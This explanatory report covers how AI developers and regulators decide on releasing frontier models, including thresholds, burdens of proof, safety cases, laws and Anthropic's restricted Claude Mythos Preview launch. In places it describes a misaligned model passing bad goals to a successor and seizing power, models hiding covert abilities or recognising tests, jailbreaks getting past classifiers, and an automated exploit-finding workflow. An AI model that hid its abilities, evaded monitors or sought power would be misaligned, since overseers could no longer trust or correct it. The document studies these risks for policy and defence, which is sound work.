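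Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gets which. If a leading model brings $10 billion in benefits, the formula would allow a release that was certain to cause $1 billion of harm, even if the victims gained nothing from the model. Few people would accept that as fair, and courts generally do not let a company injure strangers because its customers gain more than the strangers lose. A government could require compensation, or cap the risk to any one person whatever the total benefits. The US Supreme Court used the second kind of limit in its benzene opinion when it considered how likely an individual worker was to die. Such limits are harder to apply when the danger is a rare disaster that would kill thousands of people at once.

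When the possible loss is vast, even a tiny probability of harm can justify a restriction. If L were a million times larger than in the example, the threshold would fall from 2% to two in 100 million. Nobody can tell whether the risk from a new model is one in 10 million or one in a billion, so whoever imagined the largest catastrophe would win the argument. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone to hand over money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly will not come.

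One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, as the High Court of Australia did with chances below about 1% in damages claims. The limit should apply to a policy on releases as a whole, because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 releases has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%, and a regulator who dismissed each risk separately would miss it.

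A tiny estimated chance of catastrophe should be judged by the evidence behind it. American aviation guidance treats a failure that would destroy an airliner as acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can justify such a small figure because they have measured how often the parts fail and know how the failures combine. A forecaster who says that an AI model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction usually has neither kind of evidence. The forecaster should also consider tiny chances of vast benefits, such as the chance that the same model helps to stop a pandemic. If the benefits are as speculative as the danger, the two may largely cancel out. A danger with a known route to harm, such as a model helping someone grow a particular virus, deserves far more weight than one that matters only because the imagined loss is so large.

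### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before science has settled how dangerous something is. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions, which differ greatly in what they demand. The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, when environmental damage could be serious or permanent, governments should not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective steps to prevent it. This is compatible with the formula, since a measure is cost-effective only if it prevents enough harm to be worth what it costs. The declaration rules out waiting for certainty, but it does not specify how likely the damage must be.

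Stronger versions drop the comparison of costs. A 1998 statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The most demanding version Kaivanto describes forbids an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur, which amounts to a decision threshold of zero. No developer of a general-purpose model could meet this standard, because no finite number of successful tests can prove that a failure will never happen.

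The best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it forbids both the activity and the restriction, because restrictions create risks too. An AI company that withholds a model good at finding software flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from many of the people who would have repaired those flaws. Since nobody can prove that withholding the model will do no damage, a consistent supporter of the strictest version of the principle would have to oppose that as well. Supporters can avoid this contradiction only by explaining why the harms of release count for more, which requires them to weigh probabilities and losses after all.

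Some of the principle's opponents make the same mistake in reverse. Since 2013, an industry group in Europe has promoted an "innovation principle", under which officials must consider how a new rule would affect innovation. The weak form only requires them to count C. Kaivanto describes a much stronger version from the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argued in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. Any concern about a harm that hasn't happened yet is to some degree speculative, so this rule, taken literally, would let a developer go ahead despite a well-supported 30% forecast of disaster.

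Kaivanto's own approach is to compare the expected losses from the two errors and assess how well the evidence can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. If the evidence cannot distinguish them at all, regulators should avoid the error with the higher expected loss. If it can distinguish them to some extent, there is a middle range in which neither error is clearly worse, and regulators should wait and monitor the technology. He suggests small, time-limited trials for this range because they limit the losses from a mistaken release. His conclusion agrees with the two-period example, in which the best choice was a release that the developer could stop.

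### The case against delaying public release

Delay can also do permanent damage. A patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives, and an attacker may exploit a software flaw before defenders get the model that would have found it. In the two-period example, the only cost of waiting was $5 million in lost benefits. If waiting also carried a 1% chance of a separate $1 billion loss, its expected value would fall from $14.85 million to $4.85 million, and irrevocable release would be the better choice.

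*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, describes a less obvious drawback of delay. A company that delays a public release usually keeps using the model itself, so the gap grows between what its staff can use and what everyone else can. The essay's main concern is a takeover, in which an AI system with goals of its own, or a small group controlling one, seizes power. A company might use a model internally to do AI research and build a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, it may pass them on, and by the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to correct them.

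A safety check at public release would miss the step where the danger arose. Meanwhile, people outside the company would have had less chance to see what AI could do, study it or prepare. The author thinks access for a few selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, provides only a small part of these benefits. The author tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

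The author also gives reasons against public release. Rivals can use a released model for their own research or train on its outputs, which could speed up AI development overall. The author thinks this may be the greatest disadvantage of release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, though its effect over a few years is less clear. The author also allows that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models well behind the most capable ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. But this would be expensive and require discipline, and society could be unprepared if public models later improved suddenly.

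The argument adds G, the expected harm from widening the gap, to the cost side of the formula. Restricting public release is then right only when p × a × L is greater than C + G. With the earlier figures, a G of $30 million would raise the threshold from 2% to 5%. But nobody has measured G. The essay relies partly on a scenario, *AI 2027*, in which an AI company secretly automates its research, and a scenario can show how a harm might happen without showing how likely it is. The essay's author is "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good.

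Still, the argument is a valid objection to rules that apply only to public release. The gap would be widest if companies reserved frontier models for internal use, an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed. The argument is much weaker against a developer that also stops using the model internally, and it hardly applies to a choice between hosted access and open weights, because the public can use the model either way.

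### The thresholds that companies publish

Hardly any company publishes a decision threshold in the sense used here. Most publish capability thresholds instead. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which determine whether a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability is safe enough to release once it has safeguards. Companies have been much more specific about ability than about what risk they would accept:

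| Company | What the threshold measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tiers of ability, such as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats | The probability of harm that counts as acceptable |
| Anthropic | Abilities such as replacing all its researchers at up to five times their cost | How much likelier a catastrophe must become to count as "significantly more likely" |
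| xAI | Tiers of risk for each kind of harm | Any figure for those tiers |

OpenAI's framework comes close to stating a loss, since it covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But a reader can't tell whether the company would accept a 1% chance of such an incident, or one in a million. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, bases the model's Critical rating on its ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating doesn't measure how much damage people would do with Astra.

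Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a precise number, but the number doesn't measure risk. Besides the test of replacing its researchers, the company counts the threshold as met if AI research doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts by identifying levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous without further protections. Anthropic promises to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The decision threshold is based on the same comparison, but the company has not committed itself to a figure.

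Companies have reasonable grounds for using capability thresholds. A company can test a model's ability within weeks, but it cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack. An official probability of disaster might be mostly guesswork, and lawyers could later use it against the company. Yet a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes the figure down. Stelling and colleagues point out that a stated tolerance would let outsiders notice if the company later relaxed it. They found that none of the twelve companies they studied stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

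xAI published numerical criteria for release in its December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test developed with SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares the answers a model gives when asked neutrally with those it gives under pressure to lie. Stelling and colleagues had written that no company set measurable standards for its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the biology and chemistry threshold.

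Neither figure is a probability of harm. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions passes, whether those answers would barely help an attacker or would supply the one step he could not work out alone. xAI would have to estimate the number of attempts and how much the answers would help attackers to turn the answer rate into a forecast. The limit for dishonesty is even harder to interpret, since a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass.

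*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an outside critique of an earlier version of these criteria from August 2025, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", because a model's tendency to lie under pressure in short conversations reveals little about whether it would pursue dangerous goals. The critic called the thresholds nearly meaningless and complained that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the one for restricted questions. xAI had also argued that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, were no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant, but the critic noted that the criterion contained no such exception.

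The criticism of what the numbers measured is convincing, but the last complaint also shows why numbers are useful. The critic could catch xAI making an exception because the company had published a rule with no exceptions. A better criterion would be equally precise but apply to harm, for example by limiting the probability that a release causes an additional incident with more than 50 deaths within a year.

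xAI went the other way. Its next framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither figure and no other numerical criterion. xAI (2026) promises instead to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to proceed only if the risks are "acceptable". In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The grade covers the company's safety work as a whole, so it is not a verdict on the missing numbers.

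## Who has to show what before a model is released?

A decision threshold sets how much risk to accept, but tests often leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, so someone has to bear the burden of proof. Under a rule-in standard, a developer restricts a model only once the evidence shows that it is dangerous, while a rule-out standard keeps the model restricted until the evidence excludes the danger.

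### The same evidence, opposite decisions

Suppose that, after testing, there is a 40% probability that a model could greatly help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer with a rule-in standard might restrict the model only if that probability were above 95%, so it would release the model. A developer with a rule-out standard might restrict the model unless the probability were below 5%, so it would restrict this one. The two developers would make opposite decisions at any probability between 5% and 95%, even though they agree about the evidence.

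The standards also give developers different incentives to test. Under rule-in, a company that barely tests its models will rarely find proof of danger, so it can release them. Under rule-out, a model stays restricted until the company pays for tests good enough to clear it, though the company can still cheat by making little effort to draw out what the model can do.

The better standard depends on how burdensome the restriction is. In the earlier example, filters were justified once the probability of harm passed about 0.3%, and full withdrawal was better than filters only above 4.5%. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability has a 10% chance of leading to the harm, and a model without it has none. Filters are then justified once the probability that the model has the ability exceeds about 3%, but withdrawal only above 45%. At 40%, the developer should release the model with filters, which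 is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined the protections the model needed. Earlier models had needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

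Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes most of its tests as rule-out tests, in which a poor score shows that a model is below a threshold. Rule-in tests, which show that a model has crossed a threshold, must meet a higher standard and usually require trials with people.

In one such trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a 2.53-fold gain. Anthropic concluded that a gain of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of fivefold or more would add significant risk.

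Opus 4 was therefore only slightly below the lower line. If the internet group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have been a 2.9-fold gain. With groups this small, a three-point difference could easily be chance, so Anthropic had good reason not to treat the result as clearance. The trial could help to rule out danger, but it probably could not have confirmed it, because the upper line was out of reach. When the internet group scores 25%, even perfect plans are only a fourfold gain. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

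The other biology tests for ASL-3 gave mixed results:

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Virology exam with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
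| Designing viral DNA that evades safety screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Designs that worked or evaded screening, but never both |

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-4 protections but not for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, likewise said the company had not ruled out that the model could help a novice terrorist.

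Anthropic was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it released under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virus tasks, above the 50% threshold for ruling danger out but, as Anthropic observed, below the threshold for ruling it in. Anthropic accepted this inconclusive result. Other evidence suggested lower risk, including a gain of only 1.7-fold in the planning trial.

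Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had got from such tests to its conclusion. The hardest step is from a well-graded plan to a working weapon. Anthropic acknowledged it did not know how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, but the system card's account of the biology tests omits the model's figures.

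### What Anthropic added and what it left open

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new safeguards, which at first covered only biological weapons. They largely followed the layered plan of October 2024. The real-time filters are classifiers, language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable conversations. Anthropic also pays people who report jailbreaks, and outside firms search forums and black markets for jailbreaks. To prevent anyone from stealing the weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and introduced controls that require two people's authorisation.

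The policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, but did not say how robust. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, because it saw no sound way to quantify the risk. It acknowledged that others could interpret the standard more strictly. It focused on attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and provisionally left out those who might get enough help from one short exchange.

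The best evidence came from a public challenge, in which people tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. That is a serious obstacle, but a thousand equally skilled and persistent people would include about twelve who succeed, and any of them could publish the method. The safeguards therefore depend on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly, which Anthropic said it could often do within ten days. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and aimed to block fewer legitimate requests, so the company warned that they might be less robust than those in the challenge.

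Anthropic did not determine whether Opus 4 needed these measures. It called the decision precautionary, continued evaluating the model and said it might return it to ASL-2. Nine months later, Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it was still substantially uncertain whether they had passed them.

### The dispute over earlier promises

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of dropping that promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely answered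 that the company had also promised to define tests that would warn of those abilities, and that these were missing.

Anthropic had changed the policy seven months before the release and published a marked-up copy, so it does not seem to have broken the policy then in force. But a promise about future models gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it before those models arrive. The spokesperson replied that the board must approve any changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. One reader of the article argued that Anthropic might technically never have triggered the original promise, because it treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without determining that it was one.

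Anthropic had made another change eight days before the release. Its ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders excluded were those compromised by a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic describes this as a minor revision, but critics had reason to think it mattered, because it made the standard easier to meet just before the company first applied it.

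### Why danger became harder to rule out

By February 2026, Anthropic's models did well on most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. Anthropic called the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not argue convincingly that the risk was either low or high. It had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such longer studies finished.

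Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for automated research. In May 2025, every Anthropic researcher surveyed agreed that Claude Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague. In February 2026, the company still judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

A developer can prepare for this by setting a warning line below the real threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's warning line for cyberattack that spring. Google said that later versions might reach the threshold itself within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. A warning line gives a company more time, but it does not help the company decide when the real threshold has been crossed.

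Once tests cannot rule out danger in any new model, a rule-out standard restricts them all, regardless of how dangerous each one is. Anthropic could accept this at ASL-3 because the protections were affordable. Higher levels might have required security against the most capable state attackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". If Anthropic had been unable to rule out the need for such protections, it might have had to stop releasing new models. GovAI notes that Anthropic itself admitted these burdens gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

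### From safety levels to risk reports

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped assigning each model a safety level. It promised to keep the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but less depends on the answer. For example, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied strong classifiers anyway. Its decision to withhold Mythos from general release was not based on the policy.

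For the industry, Anthropic recommends that developers of models above a threshold make a "strong argument" about safety. For known weapons, they would have to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is still a rule-out standard, but the developer has to rule out a significant increase in risk rather than an ability. A developer with strong safeguards could therefore meet it even if the model contained a great deal of information about viruses.

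The new reports can reveal problems that a safety level would not show. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described an August disclosure that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. The reports cover internal-only models too, if the company thinks they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and explain why it decided to proceed.

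But outsiders can no longer simply compare a published score with a published threshold and ask why Anthropic did or did not act. They now have to assess a long argument that the company has partly redacted. GovAI objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Under version 3.0, outside review was compulsory only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company had significantly redacted the report. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review.

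The evaluator METR has since reviewed parts of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its work on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.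 That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and described flexibility as its basic design principle. Flexibility can also make a company more cautious. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy did not require it, though the company could also end such a pause without a rule for doing so. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

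### OpenAI's precautionary classification

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with "High" capability, and the company has often applied that label before confirming that a model has reached that level. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5 in August, and to the cybersecurity abilities of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

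This has much the same effect as Anthropic's provisional use of ASL-3. People get the model with extra safeguards, and the company can keep investigating what it can do. But the label becomes ambiguous, because "High" can mean either that tests demonstrated an ability or that the company could not rule it out. A forecaster who treats every High model as proven dangerous will overestimate the risk.

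Both companies were more willing to reach a firm conclusion about the next level up. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 in biology for Opus 4 partly because one expert, after two days of testing, thought the model was unlikely to help specialists much. OpenAI likewise classed GPT-5.6 Sol as below Critical for cyberattack. It makes sense to demand more evidence before taking a more expensive precaution, but the possible losses are also greater at the higher level, which lowers the probability needed to justify acting. The companies therefore cannot defend a lighter burden of proof for ruling that level out on cost alone.

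### Safety cases

In some industries, the operator of a dangerous system has to argue that it is safe before using it. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil and gas installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator then decides whether to accept it.

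A safety case starts with a claim, such as "giving the public hosted access to this model will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack by a novice". The evidence might include red-teaming results and records of how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks. The argument connects the evidence to the claim: a novice needs weeks of guidance, the classifiers block most of it, and the company will fix any gap before someone can use it for long.

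*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. For systems too advanced for people to assess, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has good reason to trust. As models become more capable, the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe fails first, as happened with Anthropic's rule-out tests.

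Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as when a tester with no training gets complete, usable instructions. Others weaken the evidence, for example by showing that the company tested different classifiers from the ones it deployed. A defeater can also show that sound evidence does not support the conclusion. For example, evidence that nobody can keep getting answers reliably for weeks does not rule out an attack that needs only one answer. The developer may also have overlooked a type of attack, and Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

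Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case in its section on misaligned models. The section has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists limitations. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could undermine several of the claims at once.

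If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. Adding a 5% chance of a shared flaw that disables all of them raises the chance of total failure to about 5%, or 500 times higher. A reviewer should therefore look first for assumptions that several claims share. The Anthropic report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is weak support for the claim that Claude can be trusted.

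Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. A company arguing for the release of its own product has an even stronger motive to assume that the product is safe.

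Anthropic concedes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Newman and colleagues go further and would have independent bodies help set the thresholds. They point out that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their products' safety. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He had earlier called for these evaluators to have access similar to an employee's.

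### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before they regulate developers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the access outsiders need to study their systems. Casper et al. therefore argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so.

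In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Science, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on the quality of evidence. They argue that policy should reflect scientific understanding and not hype, and that it should also speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers.

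The two papers largely agree about disclosure. Requiring it is a sensible first response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, because the rule is a fairly light burden if the danger turns out to be small and produces useful information if it does not. It is harder to decide whether to restrict a model while the evidence is still coming in. A government can wait more safely when the harm builds slowly, as fraud does. For a rare catastrophe, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself, so the warning from Casper and colleagues applies much more strongly.

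### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must also use independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

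California's SB 53 requires less justification. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk, but a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework or for making misleading statements about the danger.

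New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main document at release | Report to the regulator justifying the risk | Public report summarising risk assessments | Public report much like California's |
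| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

None of the three makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model, although the European Commission can order restrictions or a withdrawal afterwards. New York came closest to a direct limit on release. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Even under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have had to sue the developer and prove that the risk was unreasonable.

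## What happened after Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Training had suggested the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model but said it would not be generally available. The company gave access only to a limited group of organisations so they could look for flaws in important software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it offered the public a model of the same class, with filters on its most dangerous abilities.

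### What the model could do

Anthropic was mainly worried about cyberattacks. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

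The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. They gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, so the copies would not all find the same bug. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

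The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. A flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, was more serious because it gave a stranger full control of a file server. Every earlier reviewer and testing tool had missed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

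The clearest comparison with an earlier model involved Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the browser, which Mozilla then repaired, but Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made the task into a benchmark of 250 trials, each starting from one of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered. The model had to run its own code and copy a secret. Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and got partial control another 29 times.

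Anthropic found that almost all of those successes used the same two bugs. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier between a compromised web page and the rest of the computer. The benchmark therefore exaggerated how easily Mythos Preview could break into a complete browser. When Anthropic removed the two bugs, the model still did better than earlier ones. It could exploit four separate bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. In separate work, Mythos Preview had also linked four flaws into a browser exploit that did escape the sandbox.

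Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though such simulations lacked many of the defences of real networks. The model failed on a simulation of industrial systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking. Competitors making similar improvements could therefore expect their models to gain it too.

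Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description, which works like a fingerprint. Once the company releases the description, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text existed when the hash was published and has not changed since.

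### The forecast and the policy

Anthropic warned that the model's abilities could accelerate attacks if they became broadly available. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, because developers can use such models to repair code before they ship it. In the short run, they thought attackers could have the advantage if AI companies were careless about releases. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and then combine these into complete attacks.

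This forecast stated the conditions of access but gave no probability, no fixed period and no estimate of how many more attacks there would be, so people can still disagree about whether it was right, even with months of data.

Anthropic was more cautious than its safety policy required when it restricted the model. It assessed the risk of cyberattacks separately from the risks it assessed under that policy, and the policy included no test that outsiders could use to judge when the restriction should end.

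### Who got access, and for what

The partner programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start before other companies had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

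Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They searched their own programs and open-source software for flaws, and tested their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block suspicious ones, because a defender testing an exploit may look just like an attacker. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

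Partners could repair their own products. For open-source software, Anthropic searched for flaws itself and reported them privately to the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after each program. By convention, the finder of a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a fix appears if that is sooner, so that users have time to update.

The first results were much stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found their first 10,000 vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical, within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In open-source software, however, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported. Some had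 asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

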